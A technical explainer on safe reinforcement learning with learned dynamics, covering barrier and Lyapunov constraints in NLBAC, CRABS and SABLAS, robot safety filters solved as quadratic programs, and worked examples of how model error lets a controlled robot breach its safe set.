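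With a relative degree of two, NLBAC applies the same formula to Φ₁:

Φ₂(k) = Φ₁(k+1) − Φ₁(k) + κ₂Φ₁(k)

Writing κ₁ for the first constant and substituting for Φ₁ turns Φ₂ ≥ 0 into a condition on three successive values of h:

h(k+2) ≥ (2 − κ₁ − κ₂)h(k+1) − (1 − κ₁)(1 − κ₂)h(k)

The buffer supplies the state for h(k), and the neural ODE predicts the other two states. To make the second prediction, NLBAC uses the policy to select another action at the first predicted state.

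Suppose the robot's input is its acceleration and both constants are 0.1. The robot is 1 metre from the wall, and the model predicts that it will be 0.9 metres away after a tenth of a second. The right-hand side is 0.81, so the robot may cover at most 9 centimetres in the second interval after covering 10 in the first, and so it must brake at about one metre per second squared, as in the continuous-time version. A relative degree of three adds one more layer and one more prediction.

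NLBAC also imposes the barrier condition at unsafe states, which trains the policy to return to the safe set.

### The Lyapunov term

A Lyapunov function has to decrease on the way to the goal. NLBAC trains a Lyapunov network L, which estimates the discounted sum of future distances to the goal under the current policy. Plain distance is a poor choice when an obstacle forces a detour, because it must grow for a while.

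Suppose a robot is 5, 6, 4, 2 and 0 metres from the goal at successive steps. The distance rises at first, but the undiscounted sum of future distances falls from 12 to 6, then to 2 and 0.

NLBAC trains L much as it trains the critic. It adjusts the estimate at each recorded state towards the next distance plus the discounted estimate at the next recorded state. This uses only real transitions. The neural ODE enters through the constraint

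L(x̂(k+1)) ≤ (1 − β)L(x(k))

which requires L to shrink by at least a fraction β at every step.

In the BLAC paper, Zhao and colleagues give conditions under which such a decrease, even if it holds only on average over the states the policy visits, brings the expected distance to the goal down to zero. They call this stability in mean cost and note that it concerns only where the system ends up. A system with this property could still stray far from the goal first.

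### Turning violations into a penalty

For each condition, NLBAC adds up the violations over the batch. For a barrier condition with relative degree r, the total is

S = Σ max(0, −Φᵣ)

The sum S includes only negative values of Φᵣ. Otherwise, a state with Φᵣ = 0.1 would cancel one with Φᵣ = −0.1, and a policy could make up for a collision by being cautious in other states. S is zero only if every state in the batch satisfies the condition.

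The policy update then reduces

−R + λS + (c/2)S²

where R is the usual Soft Actor-Critic objective. The number λ, called a multiplier, sets the price of a violation, and c sets the strength of the squared penalty. The Lyapunov condition adds its own sum and multiplier. From time to time NLBAC raises each multiplier by c times the remaining violation, and c itself grows throughout training. This is the augmented Lagrangian method.

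A small example shows why the method uses both terms. Suppose a robot's speed limit is 1 metre per second and the objective to minimise is ½(u − 1.5)², where u is its speed. With c = 9 and λ = 0, the best speed is 1.05 metres per second. Raising λ by 9 × 0.05 gives 0.45, and the best speed becomes 1.005. Each further round with c = 9 divides the violation by ten. Without the multiplier, the robot would stay at 1.05.

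The common alternative, dual ascent, leaves out the squared term and raises λ by a learning rate times the violation. With a learning rate of 0.1, the robot starts at its preferred speed and each round removes only a tenth of the violation. A high learning rate can make training oscillate. Zhao and colleagues compared dual ascent with the augmented Lagrangian method over fifteen random seeds, using five fixed learning rates for dual ascent on one task and decaying rates on two others. Dual ascent caused many more safety violations, and the augmented Lagrangian method had the fewest for most of training.

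Because S is never negative, the multipliers can only rise, so a violation caused by an early model error increases the penalty on violations for the rest of training. The loss also treats progress (the Lyapunov condition) and safety (the barrier condition) as the same kind of constraint. NLBAC's main policy can therefore sacrifice some of either to improve the other, whereas the usual remedy for a conflict relaxes the Lyapunov condition and keeps the barrier strict.

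### When safety and progress conflict

The BLAC paper describes two kinds of conflict. The robot may get stuck in front of an obstacle, as when its goal lies behind a wall. The target may also enter a dangerous area, where a policy that follows it will break the safety condition.

For such cases, NLBAC trains a second policy, the backup, with the barrier condition as its only constraint. The backup is trained as if it will act for one step and then return control to the main policy, so it favours safe actions that leave the main policy in a good position to continue. A designer can require more randomness from the backup, which helps the robot escape when it is trapped.

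The designer writes the switching rule for each task. In the unicycle task, the backup takes over when the vehicle has been stuck near an obstacle for some time. It hands control back once the vehicle has moved far enough away or a time limit has passed.

The backup policy learns from penalties on the same model's predictions as the main policy, and nothing checks its actions before they reach the system, so it is not a safety filter. The pseudocode stores a transition only when the main policy chose the action, so the backup's steps in these difficult situations never enter the buffer, and the neural ODE doesn't learn from them.

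### Learning the barrier as well

If an engineer does not know a suitable h in advance, NLBAC learns a barrier certificate H from a signal that is zero at acceptable states and a negative constant D at violations. H is the discounted sum of this signal under the current policy, so it is zero at states from which the policy never causes a violation and negative everywhere else.

The condition on H has the same form as before:

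H(x̂(k+1)) ≥ (1 − ε)H(x(k))

H is trained like a critic, so training it needs no model. The neural ODE again predicts the next state for the constraint. One prediction is enough whatever the relative degree, because H already reflects later consequences.

H has no safety margin, however, because its maximum is zero and safe states have exactly that value. If D is −20, the discount is 0.99 and the policy will commit a single violation 500 steps from now, H is about −0.13. A network's approximation error could easily hide the difference between that and zero.

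This version of NLBAC uses no backup policy. Zhao and colleagues argue that if the policy causes violations at states where safety and progress conflict, H becomes negative there, and later policies learn to avoid those states.

### The experiments

Zhao and colleagues tested NLBAC on four simulated tasks. In the simplest, a unicycle must reach a destination without hitting fixed obstacles. The barrier uses a point ahead of the unicycle's centre. Steering immediately moves that point sideways, so both inputs affect h directly and the relative degree is one.

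In the car-following task, which has a relative degree of two, the policy controls the acceleration of the fourth car in a line of five. It should keep the gap to the car ahead between 9 and 10, and must never let the gap in front or behind fall below 2.5. The planar aircraft task has a relative degree of three. The aircraft must reach a destination while avoiding obstacles, keeping within a height range and staying close to a safety pilot. These three tasks use control intervals of 0.02 seconds. The last task uses a quadrotor simulated in a physics engine and has no hand-written barrier.

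Each result averages ten random seeds, or five for the quadrotor. Training lasted 200 episodes, or 1,100 for the quadrotor. The table gives the average safety cost per episode over the last 50 episodes.

| Task | Steps predicted with a hand-written barrier | NLBAC, hand-written barrier | NLBAC, learned certificate | SAC-RCBF | Best of the other five baselines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unicycle | 1 | 0.00 | 0.51 | 0.00 | 3.48 |
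| Car following | 2 | 0.00 | not tested | 0.00 | 63.21 |
| Planar aircraft | 3 | 0.66 | 0.28 | 4.54 | 6,309.82 |
| Quadrotor | none | none | 0.09 | not tested | 204.88 |

Safety cost reflects how severe violations are as well as how often they occur. An aircraft that flies far outside its permitted range builds up a very large cost, so the figure of 6,309.82 is not a count of accidents.

The other five baselines use less information. Three (CPO, PPO-Lagrangian and TRPO-Lagrangian) limit cumulative cost without a model. MBPPO-Lagrangian limits it with a learned model, and LAC has a Lyapunov condition but no barrier. None of the five has a hand-written h like NLBAC's, which specifies where the danger is before any violation occurs. The learned certificate gives a fairer comparison, and it still performs far better than all five.

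The closest competitor is SAC-RCBF, introduced in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Robust Control Barrier Functions* (Emam, Notomista and colleagues, 2021). It starts from a known model and uses Gaussian processes to estimate the disturbance missing from the model. A safety filter then corrects the policy's action so that the barrier condition holds for every disturbance within a chosen number of standard deviations of the estimate. If no action can achieve this, the filter allows a violation at a high penalty. The training algorithm also differentiates through the correction, so the policy learns to account for it.

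Unlike SAC-RCBF, NLBAC has no approximate physical model or explicit allowance for error, but it matched SAC-RCBF's safety cost on two tasks, had a lower one on the aircraft task, and earned more reward. On the aircraft task, where arrival earns a bonus of 1,500, NLBAC averaged about 1,498 and SAC-RCBF averaged 82. NLBAC trained in under three hours there, while SAC-RCBF took almost 27, which Zhao and colleagues attribute to the computation needed for the filter's optimisation.

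The table covers only the end of training. NLBAC causes violations before then, and it can cause more of them early on when it has to learn the certificate from scratch.

The experiments also don't show how much, if at all, the neural ODE contributes to NLBAC's safety results. The only ablation concerns the augmented Lagrangian method, and no test replaces the neural ODE with a one-step network while keeping the rest of NLBAC the same.

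After training, Zhao and colleagues made the unicycle's slope disturbance up to nine times as strong, scaled its speed by factors from 0.6 to 1.5, and ran similar tests on the aircraft. The safety costs of NLBAC and SAC-RCBF stayed at or near zero, although the unicycle earned noticeably less reward when its speed changed. NLBAC's policy does not use the neural ODE at run time, so these tests measure how much change the policy tolerates, not how accurate the model is.

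### What the theorem assumes

For the version with a learned certificate, Zhao and colleagues prove that the set of states from which the current policy never causes a violation does not shrink from one policy update to the next. They also prove that this set eventually, in the limit, contains every state from which some policy could stay safe, and that the expected reward from states already in the set never falls between updates.

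The theorem requires ε ≥ 1. With ε = 1, the new policy's next state must have H = 0, meaning the old policy would be safe from there. The same condition applies at every later state, so the new policy never leaves the old safe set. Every state that was safe stays safe, and any state from which one action can reach the old safe set becomes safe too. Where no such action exists, the policy moves to the next state with the highest H.

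This argument is sound for the idealised algorithm, but the implementation differs from it at each step:

| | Theorem | Implementation |
|---|---|---|
| Next state | The true one | The neural ODE's prediction |
| States checked | Every state | A batch from the replay buffer |
| Certificate | Exact for the current policy | A network still in training |
| Condition | Satisfied wherever possible | Encouraged by a penalty |
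| Policy search | Over all policies | Gradient steps from the current policy |

Zhao and colleagues acknowledge the last difference, noting that gradient steps usually find only a locally optimal policy, with a safe set smaller than the largest possible one.

Soft Actor-Critic may also fail to meet the theorem's requirement that the first policy have at least one safe state. A state is safe only if the probability of a violation from it is exactly zero, but Soft Actor-Critic gives every allowed action some probability. Given unlimited time, a unicycle following such a policy has a small chance of hitting an obstacle from almost any starting point, so its safe set could be empty.

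Using predicted states matters most for a real system, and it affects hand-written barriers too. Suppose the policy drives the robot towards the wall at exactly the limit, u = p, and the model misses a slope that adds 0.1 metres per second to the robot's speed. Every predicted state satisfies the barrier condition, so the training penalty is zero, but the real robot, starting two metres away, hits the wall after about three seconds.

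NLBAC's constraints have no term for this kind of error. In their conclusion, Zhao and colleagues say that the gap between the real dynamics and the neural ODE needs to shrink further, and suggest ensembles or models that predict a probability distribution. *Certifiable Safe Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Control-Affine Dynamics Approximation* (2026) uses adaptive conformal prediction to add an estimate of the uncertainty that a learned model brings into the safety constraint.

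### Aiming for no violations at all

CRABS, an earlier algorithm from Luo and Ma's *Learning Barrier Certificates* (2021), treated model error as part of the constraint. Luo and Ma argue that a method that learns about danger by comparing safe and unsafe trajectories can't avoid violations during training. NLBAC's learned certificate has this limitation because the signal behind H stays at zero until a violation occurs.

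CRABS starts from a policy that is safe but earns little reward. Its model T̂ predicts a set of possible next states instead of a single one, and the model is calibrated if this set always contains the true next state. CRABS then trains a barrier network h so that, wherever h(s) ≥ 0,

min h(s′) ≥ 0, over all s′ in T̂(s, π(s))

If the model is calibrated, the condition covers the real next state. A system that follows policy π from a state where h is at least zero therefore always stays in that region.

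The region must also contain the starting state s₀ and exclude every unsafe state. CRABS builds both requirements into the formula

h(s) = 1 − log(1 + e^(f(s) − f(s₀))) − B(s)

where f is a neural network and B is a hand-written function, close to zero at typical safe states and above 1 at unsafe ones. At the start, the logarithm is about 0.69 and h is about 0.31. At an unsafe state h is negative whatever f is. Training then only has to enforce the condition on next states. CRABS does this by searching for states where the worst predicted outcome breaks the condition and adjusting the network there.

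To explore, CRABS generates several noisy versions of the policy's action. It takes one of these actions only if h stays acceptable at the worst predicted next state, and otherwise uses the certified policy. The new data reduce the model's uncertainty, so its prediction sets shrink and CRABS can certify a larger region.

CRABS had no violations in four runs on each of four pendulum and cart-pole tasks. The baselines caused at least 80 unsafe episodes even on a simple pendulum, and hundreds on other tasks. Luo and Ma also replaced the learned barrier with a hand-written function that excluded unsafe states but did not necessarily satisfy the condition on next states. That version had many violations and earned little reward.

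These tasks have only two to four state dimensions, and Luo and Ma say that larger systems would need far more data to train an accurate enough model. The guarantee also depends on calibration, which requires the model's prediction set to contain the true next state. CRABS only approximates this. Its set consists of the mean predictions of several networks, and these few points will almost never include the exact next state. The spread between the predictions gives some protection, but all the networks can be wrong in the same direction. Luo and Ma describe calibration under distribution shift as an open question.

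In *Safe exploration in model-based reinforcement learning using control barrier functions*, Cohen and Belta (2023) keep safety separate from learning. They criticise methods that use a value function as the safety certificate while still learning it. The safety guarantee then depends on the learning having converged, which depends on conditions that nobody can verify in practice. NLBAC's learned certificate is open to the same criticism.

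Their controller adds a correction to whatever input the learned policy proposes:

−c g(x)ᵀ∇B(x)ᵀ

Here c is a positive constant, g is the effect of the input, and B is a barrier function that grows without limit as the state approaches the edge of the safe set. The correction pushes the system back from the edge without using the drift f. The proof holds however well or badly the policy is trained, provided that the policy's inputs stay bounded near the edge. It also requires the true g, inputs that can affect B near the edge, and actuators strong enough to deliver the correction.

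## How do predictions become constraints in a safety filter?

NLBAC applies its conditions only during training, whereas a safety filter applies them at every control step.

### One inequality for each danger

At each step the filter solves a small problem:

minimise ‖u − u_des‖² subject to ∇h(x) · F̂(x, u) ≥ −αh(x)

Here u_des is the input that the policy, planner or human driver proposes. If the model has the control-affine form F̂ = f̂(x) + ĝ(x)u, the constraint becomes

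(∇h · ĝ)u ≥ −αh − ∇h · f̂

The sensors supply x, so u is the only unknown, and the inequality is linear in u. Minimising a squared distance subject to linear constraints is a quadratic program (QP). If any input satisfies the constraints, this QP has exactly one solution, and standard software can find it within milliseconds.

Suppose a robot takes a forward and a sideways speed as its inputs. A pillar stands straight ahead, and the robot is 1 metre from the edge of the required clearance, so h = 1. The learned model predicts that the sloping floor adds 0.3 metres per second towards the pillar. With α = 1 per second, the forward command may be at most 0.7 metres per second. If the planner proposes 1.5 forward and 0.4 sideways, the filter reduces the forward speed to 0.7. It leaves the sideways speed at 0.4 because moving sideways does not change the distance at that instant.

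With a single constraint and no limits on the input, the solution has a formula. Let a be the vector ĝᵀ∇h and b the right-hand side of the inequality. If a · u_des is at least b, the filter changes nothing. Otherwise it applies

u = u_des + a(b − a · u_des)/‖a‖²

The vector a sets the direction of the correction, so a model with the wrong sign in ĝ would make the filter push the robot towards the pillar.

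More obstacles add more inequalities. The filter can also include a Lyapunov condition, because it too is linear in u. Hu and colleagues use both kinds of constraint for their surgical robot. One network with a single hidden layer of 64 neurons outputs both f̂ and ĝ.

### What the filter has to differentiate

If an engineer writes h by hand and the relative degree is one, the filter needs only the values f̂(x) and ĝ(x), not their derivatives. If h is a network, the filter also needs its gradient. *Extracting exact Lie derivatives without backpropagation* (Kamaldar, 2026) lists what the processor must compute in every control cycle: the value of h and its rates of change along the drift and along each column of ĝ. Estimating these rates by finite differences would introduce an error, so the processor would enforce a slightly different constraint from the one in the safety analysis. Automatic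 differentiation applies the chain rule exactly and leaves only rounding errors.

It comes in two modes. Reverse mode is the backward pass used in training, and it returns the whole gradient. Forward mode computes the rate of change along one direction in a single pass, using dual numbers of the form a + bε, where ε² = 0. For h = x² at x = 3, with a drift of −2, the network's input is 3 − 2ε, and

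(3 − 2ε)² = 9 − 12ε

The 9 is the value of h, and the −12 is its rate of change along the drift.

In three experiments on a microcontroller, Kamaldar found that reverse mode was faster than sequential forward passes, but its memory use grew with network depth, while the forward passes used a constant amount. Kamaldar assumes known dynamics, but a filter built on a neural ODE also has to evaluate F̂.

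A higher relative degree requires derivatives of the neural ODE too. Take the robot with an acceleration command a, and suppose a network d̂(p) has learned that the robot closes on the wall slightly faster than its speedometer shows:

dp/dt = −v − d̂(p), dv/dt = a

With h = p, the first derivative of h is −v − d̂(p), which does not contain a. The second is

d²h/dt² = −a + d̂′(p)(v + d̂(p))

The input now appears, but so does d̂′, the network's slope. If the network had corrected only the acceleration, its value would have been enough, without the slope. *Online Learning-Enhanced High Order Adaptive Safety Control* (Pan, Catellani and colleagues, 2025) points out that, in general, a relative degree of r requires the network's derivatives up to order r − 1.

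Their filter solves its QP 100 times a second. In an 18 km/h wind, their quadrotor kept further from the obstacle after it had flown through the wind. In the successor paper, *Neural Barriers*, Pan and colleagues write that the earlier method had no proof of safety and that training delays led to violations.

Some papers combine neural ODEs with barrier or Lyapunov conditions but provide no evidence about filters that rely on learned dynamics, because they don't use the neural ODE as a learned dynamics model. *Opt-ODENet* (Miao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) assumes that the true f and g are known, and its neural ODE is the whole control loop, including a learned controller and a QP. *LyaNet* (Jimenez Rodriguez, Ames and Yue, 2022) uses a neural ODE to classify images, with a Lyapunov condition that steers the ODE's internal state towards the correct label.

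### Choosing how fast the input changes

If F̂ is not control-affine, the barrier condition is no longer linear in u, and the filter's problem is no longer a QP. Ames, Notomista and colleagues (2020), in *Integral Control Barrier Functions for Dynamically Defined Control Laws*, avoid this by treating the current input as part of the state. The filter then chooses how fast the input changes:

du/dt = φ(x, u) + v

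Here φ is the change that the ordinary controller wants and v is the filter's correction. For a barrier h that depends only on the state, they define an extended barrier

h_e(x, u) = ∇h(x) · F(x, u) + αh(x)

which measures how comfortably the current input satisfies the original barrier condition. They then impose a barrier condition on h_e itself, dh_e/dt ≥ −γh_e for a positive constant γ. By the chain rule, v appears in dh_e/dt multiplied by ∂h_e/∂u, so the new condition is linear in v however complicated F is. This is the stacking that Xiao and Belta use for a high relative degree, since putting an integrator in front of the input raises the relative degree by one.

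Suppose the robot approaches the wall at a speed equal to the square of its command, so dp/dt = −u². With h = p and α = 1, the extended barrier is p − u². If φ = 0 and γ = 1, the condition for a positive command is

v ≤ (p − 2u²)/(2u)

When the robot is 1 metre from the wall, its speed limit is 1 metre per second. At u = 0.5, the filter lets the command rise by up to 0.5 per second. At u = 0.9, the robot moves at 0.81 metres per second, which is still below the limit, but the filter must already lower the command by at least 0.34 per second because the limit drops as the robot gets closer to the wall.

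A designer who already has a controller π(x) needs φ to make the input follow it. According to *Integral Control Barrier Functions with Input Delay* (2026), a common choice is

φ = (∂π/∂x)F + (α_φ/2)(π(x) − u)

The first term tracks changes in π(x) as the state moves, and the second reduces any remaining difference between u and π(x). Without corrections from the filter, this difference shrinks as e^(−α_φt/2).

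The same method can enforce limits on the input. Ames and colleagues simulated a car with a target speed of 24 metres per second, following another car travelling at 14. Their filter kept the gap in metres at least 1.8 times the following car's speed in metres per second, and kept the wheel force within its limit. However, the proof for both constraints together assumes that the QP always has a solution. They do not establish when it does, and they take the dynamics, the barrier and the controller as given.

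### Can the car still escape?

In *Neural Integral Control Barrier Functions for Agile Collision Avoidance*, Vamsi, Zinage and colleagues learn all three of these from data. They first train the neural ODE on random inputs, then train a nominal controller to imitate MPPI, a planner that samples many input sequences and predicts where each one leads. The planner demonstrates on an empty track. They disturb some of its actions because the filter will later push the car into states the planner would not visit by itself.

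The barrier network then needs examples of safe and unsafe states. Labelling states by position alone, positive outside an obstacle and negative inside, is wrong for a fast car. At 4 metres per second with a maximum deceleration of 5 metres per second squared, a car needs 1.6 metres to stop, so it may be unable to avoid a wall 1 metre away.

Vamsi and colleagues instead label a state by its viability, meaning whether the car can still escape. From each sampled state they simulate 22 emergency manoeuvres through the learned dynamics for 1.5 seconds. Eighteen combine one of three braking levels with one of six steering policies, and four are swerves at full throttle. The simulation includes the limited speed of the steering and the lag of the motor. For each manoeuvre, the program records the smallest clearance c along the way, and the label is

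y = tanh(max c / κ)

where the maximum runs over the manoeuvres and κ sets the scale. The label is positive if at least one manoeuvre avoids the obstacle.

Such labels also suit a barrier function better than distance does. Once the car begins its best manoeuvre, the smallest clearance on the rest of the path can't be lower than the smallest clearance on the whole path. Some input therefore keeps the label from falling, as long as the rest of that manoeuvre is still among the options and the horizon is long enough. Distance lacks this property because a fast car close to a wall gets closer whatever it does. However, training only fits the network to the labels and does not test the barrier condition.

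In a sample of 12,000 states around an obstacle, 8.57% were unsafe under geometric labels and 10.95% under viability labels. The difference depends strongly on speed. Below 1 metre per second, a collision was already unavoidable from only 0.34% of the geometrically safe states, compared with 4.37% above 4 metres per second. At 5 metres per second, the learned unsafe region extended about 1.5 metres along the direction of approach.

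A library of manoeuvres is finite, so it can miss an escape route and label a safe state unsafe. The method relabelled 6.53% of the geometrically safe states as unsafe with one manoeuvre and 2.61% with eighteen. Adding more made almost no difference. Simulating for longer than half a second changed nothing, which Vamsi and colleagues attribute to every manoeuvre having stopped the car by then, but this can't be true of the full-throttle swerves. A car that has stopped clear of a fixed obstacle stays safe, whereas a swerve is known to be safe only until the simulation ends.

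Errors in the neural ODE affect this filter through both the labels and the constraint. Suppose the model predicts a maximum deceleration of 5 metres per second squared, but the real car can reach only 4. At 4 metres per second, the car needs 2 metres to stop, but the model predicts 1.6. The program therefore labels states between 1.6 and 2 metres from a wall as safe, even though the car can no longer stop in time. In those states, the constraint also overestimates how much a brake command will slow the car, so the filter may brake too gently.

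The method's safety margin does not address this problem. The filter enforces h ≥ 0.2 instead of h ≥ 0 because 0.2 was the smallest value tested at which the barrier network scored no unsafe state in a held-out set as safe. With no margin, it scored 1.70% of the unsafe states near obstacles as safe. But the held-out labels come from the same neural ODE, so this test reveals errors in the barrier network, not in the dynamics.

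### Hard limits and soft barriers

A barrier condition can require a larger input than the actuators can deliver. *Safe Control Under Input Limits with Neural Control Barrier Functions* (Liu, Liu and Dolan, 2022) calls a state irrecoverable if no available input preserves safety. If such a state lies on the boundary of the safe set, the QP has no solution there.

Vamsi and colleagues make sure that their QP always has one by adding a slack variable s to each barrier row:

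minimise ‖Wv‖² + ρ‖s‖² subject to Pv + s ≥ Q, with v within the actuator limits

P and Q contain the conditions for nearby obstacles and walls, W puts the inputs on a common scale, and ρ is the penalty on slack. The limits on each actuator's range and speed have no slack. If the barrier requires a command to fall at 3 units per second but the actuator's limit is 2, the filter lowers the command at 2 units per second and the slack makes up the remaining 1.

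Relaxing the barrier instead of the actuator limits is sensible because a motor cannot exceed its maximum torque. But because the barrier can be relaxed, Vamsi and colleagues prove only that the inputs stay within their limits from an admissible start, even if the learned barrier is useless. They do not prove that the car stays on the track. Their QP had a solution at all 74,590 control steps for which they recorded feasibility, but the slack guarantees a solution, so this is not evidence of safety.

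A quadratic penalty on the slack also relaxes the barrier condition slightly, even when the actuators could meet it in full. With one input, one constraint row and unit weights, the slack covers a fraction 1/(1 + ρ) of every correction. This fraction is 0.1% for ρ = 999, and it shrinks as the penalty grows but never reaches zero.

Other filters also use slack to relax their constraints. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) describes a filter with a learned barrier and a penalised slack variable, and assesses the barrier condition by observing the closed loop instead of proving that it holds. Liu and colleagues also add slack in practice and state that the guarantee is lost when the input saturates.

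One remedy is to shrink the safe set until slack is rarely needed. One program searches the set's boundary for states where the actuators are too weak to keep the system inside it, and another adjusts the barrier network to exclude those states. For a quadcopter balancing a pendulum, the actuators were strong enough at 99% of sampled boundary states, compared with 79% for a hand-designed barrier. This method assumes that the dynamics are fully known. With a neural ODE, the search would find only the states where the model predicts that the actuators are too weak.

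### The racing test

Vamsi and colleagues tested their filter on a simulated small-scale racing car with six state variables and saturating tyres. The car had to drive through a cluttered track 50 metres long and 4 metres wide. They froze every parameter and then ran each controller on 200 new layouts, on a surface with the same friction as in training. An episode counts as unsafe if the car hits something or leaves the track. At 4.0 metres per second, the outcomes were:

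| Controller | Succeeded | Unsafe | Stalled | Ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPPI planner alone | 168 | 12 | 20 | 0 |
| Planner with analytical filter | 55 | 70 | 18 | 57 |
| Planner with learned filter | 169 | 0 | 31 | 0 |
| Imitation controller with learned filter | 155 | 1 | 44 | 0 |

The learned filter eliminated all twelve unsafe episodes. This is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.0005), although zero failures in 200 runs is still compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 1.5%. The number of successes hardly changed, while stalls rose from 20 to 31. The filter therefore mostly replaced crashes with stalls in front of obstacles, which is a better outcome for a real car.

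At 3.5 metres per second the filter could improve safety only slightly, because the planner alone was unsafe just once. With the filter, the planner was never unsafe, but it succeeded 166 times instead of 172. The imitation controller with the filter was unsafe three times, more often than the unfiltered planner. The planner sampled only 50 input sequences per step in these tests, and with more samples it might need less correction from the filter at 4.0 metres per second too.

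The analytical filter made the same planner far more dangerous. This filter applies a stacked barrier condition like Xiao and Belta's to a kinematic model, which assumes that the car goes exactly where its wheels point. For a car with a wheelbase of 33 centimetres and front wheels turned by 17 degrees, the model predicts a turn radius of about 1.1 metres at any speed. But at 4 metres per second, with a tyre friction coefficient of 1, the tightest turn the car can make has a radius of about 1.6 metres. The filter can therefore approve a swerve that the car cannot make.

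A filter with the wrong model can therefore be worse than no filter, because it sets the final control input. It overrides the planner near obstacles, where mistakes are most dangerous, and can replace a workable input with one that is safe only according to the model. Vamsi and colleagues give the same explanation, that the barrier was certified for dynamics other than the car's.

They also ran this baseline themselves, and it has no viability labels, so it differs from their filter in more than the model. The result is good evidence that a bad model can make a filter harmful, but it does not show how much of the learned filter's advantage comes from the neural ODE, or whether an accurate physical tyre model would do as well. Testing the learned filter with the kinematic model in place of F̂ would help to answer that.

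Vamsi and colleagues tested other parts of their design on the twelve layouts where the planner alone was unsafe. One row in the QP limits the predicted sideways acceleration to 80% of the available grip. Without it, the lowest barrier value fell from 0.29 to −0.05, so the car left the learned safe set, and the share of steps with active slack rose from 0.16% to 2.77%. Removing the 0.2 margin lowered the lowest barrier value only to 0.20. No version had an unsafe episode, so twelve layouts are too few to rank these choices by their effect on crashes.

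The filter takes 7 to 8 milliseconds per step on one processor core, within the 20-millisecond control period. It fails at 6 metres per second, where the front tyres saturate and the effect of steering on the wall barrier changes sign. The filter acts on this local slope and looks only one step ahead, so it steers into the wall. Vamsi and colleagues suggest that a fix will require a filter that plans further ahead.

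### The comparison with SABLAS

SABLAS trains a policy and a barrier together, with violations of the barrier condition as a penalty, and has no filter at run time. Qin, Sun and Fan (2022), in *SABLAS*, designed it for systems whose equations are unknown, and it uses a learned model in an unusual way. The loss is calculated from

s̄ = s_nom + constant(s_real − s_nom)

where s_nom is the model's predicted next state and s_real is the recorded one. The software treats the bracket as a constant when it differentiates. The value of s̄ is then the real next state, but its gradient comes from the model. A model error can send an update in a poor direction, but it cannot hide a violation in the data, as it can in NLBAC. When Qin and colleagues used the predicted state alone in a simulated drone task, the trained controller was less safe.

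Vamsi and colleagues compared their filter with SABLAS over 100 test episodes on a double integrator, a system whose input is its acceleration:

| | Learned filter | SABLAS |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | 100% | 98.49% |
| Reached the goal | 71% | 89% |
| Stayed within input limits | 100% | 53.38% |
| Cost (lower is better) | 16,758 | 11,474 |

The filter was slightly safer than SABLAS and always stayed within the input limits, but it reached the goal less often and had a higher cost. Vamsi and colleagues attribute SABLAS's better goal rate to joint training, which lets the policy learn to make progress and avoid danger together. A filter only corrects a controller that has learned its task separately.

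The difference in input compliance is less informative than it looks. Vamsi and colleagues attribute SABLAS's low figure to a penalty for exceeding the limits that competes with the task objective. But Qin and colleagues' published loss contains no such penalty, and their experiments used a drone and a ship, not a double integrator. Without a term for the limits, training does not push the policy to stay within them. Bounding the policy's output would have fixed this, though it might have reduced safety. It is also unclear how the figure is defined, because Vamsi and colleagues describe it as a share of episodes, but 53.38% of 100 episodes is not a whole number.

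## How does model error pass into the constraints?

A controller can satisfy every constraint under the learned model F̂ while the real system, which follows F, leaves the safe set. How far it strays depends on the size of the model error, how steeply h changes, and how strongly the inputs can act on h.

### From a rate error to a distance

Suppose a controller always satisfies the learned condition ∇h · F̂ ≥ −αh, and that F and F̂ differ by at most ε wherever the system goes. The true rate of change of h is

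dh/dt = ∇h · F̂ + ∇h · (F − F̂)

The first term is at least −αh. The second is at worst −Mε, where M is an upper bound on the length of the gradient ∇h. This gives

dh/dt ≥ −αh − Mε

and, by the same exponential argument as for the exact model,

h(t) ≥ h(0)e^(−αt) − (Mε/α)(1 − e^(−αt))

As time passes, the right-hand side approaches −Mε/α. The system may leave the safe set, but h can't fall below that value.

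Return to the robot and the unmodelled slope that adds 0.1 metres per second towards the wall. Here h = p, so M = 1. With α = 5 per second, a robot that drives as fast as the filter allows uses u = 5p, and its true motion is

dp/dt = −5p − 0.1

The distance p settles at −0.02 metres, where the right-hand side is zero. The robot ends up 2 centimetres inside the wall, or pressed against it if the wall is solid. Starting two metres away, it makes contact after 0.9 seconds.

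A larger α reduces the intrusion. With α = 1 the robot would settle 10 centimetres inside the wall, and with α = 50 only 2 millimetres. A larger α also lets the robot approach the wall faster, and in a digital controller with an interval of 0.02 seconds, α cannot exceed 50 because αΔt must not exceed 1. The speed at the moment of contact is 0.1 metres per second in all three cases, because the filter's model predicts that the robot has stopped at p = 0.

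Only the component of model error along ∇h affects the constraint. In this example, an error in the predicted motion parallel to the wall does no harm, and an unmodelled slope that pushes the robot away from the wall would make it stop 2 centimetres early. Average prediction error does not distinguish errors by direction, so it is a poor guide to safety.

Control theorists call this kind of guarantee input-to-state safety, meaning that the system stays in a somewhat larger set whose size depends on the disturbance. *Safety Under State Uncertainty* (2025) derives a general version for errors in the applied input. Its enlarged set contains the states with h ≥ α⁻¹(−ζ), where α may be any suitable increasing function and ζ grows with the largest error. The result above is the case where α is linear and ζ = Mε.

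A steady error is much more harmful than a random one of the same size. If the slope's 0.1 metres per second were instead random noise with that standard deviation, drawn afresh every 0.02 seconds, the robot's final position would scatter around the wall with a standard deviation of about 5 millimetres, because the noise would push it back as often as forward. This limits what the robustness test in *V-OCBF* can establish. *V-OCBF* added zero-mean noise, up to 20% of the possible control action, to a ground vehicle's safe actions. Safety rates fell only mildly, which the paper treats as evidence that the method tolerates errors in the learned dynamics. But a learned model's error is usually the same whenever the state is the same, and zero-mean noise does not reproduce this.

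### Errors in the effect of the input

The slope is an error in the drift, the motion that happens without any input. An error in the effect of the input can do the same damage.

Put the robot on a conveyor belt that carries it towards the wall at 1 metre per second, and let u now be its commanded speed away from the wall. The model knows the belt's speed exactly but overestimates the effect of the command by 10%:

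Model: dp/dt = −1 + 1.1u
Real system: dp/dt = −1 + u

With α = 5, the filter requires −1 + 1.1u ≥ −5p. The lowest command that satisfies this is u = (1 − 5p)/1.1. Under this command, the real robot stops where u = 1, which is at p = −0.02, again 2 centimetres inside the wall.

The same wrong coefficient is harmless further from the wall. At one metre, the filter lets the robot drive towards the wall with u = −3.64. The model predicts an approach at 5 metres per second, but the robot approaches at only 4.64. The overestimate becomes dangerous within 20 centimetres of the wall, where the robot has to drive against the belt and its motors deliver less than the model predicts.

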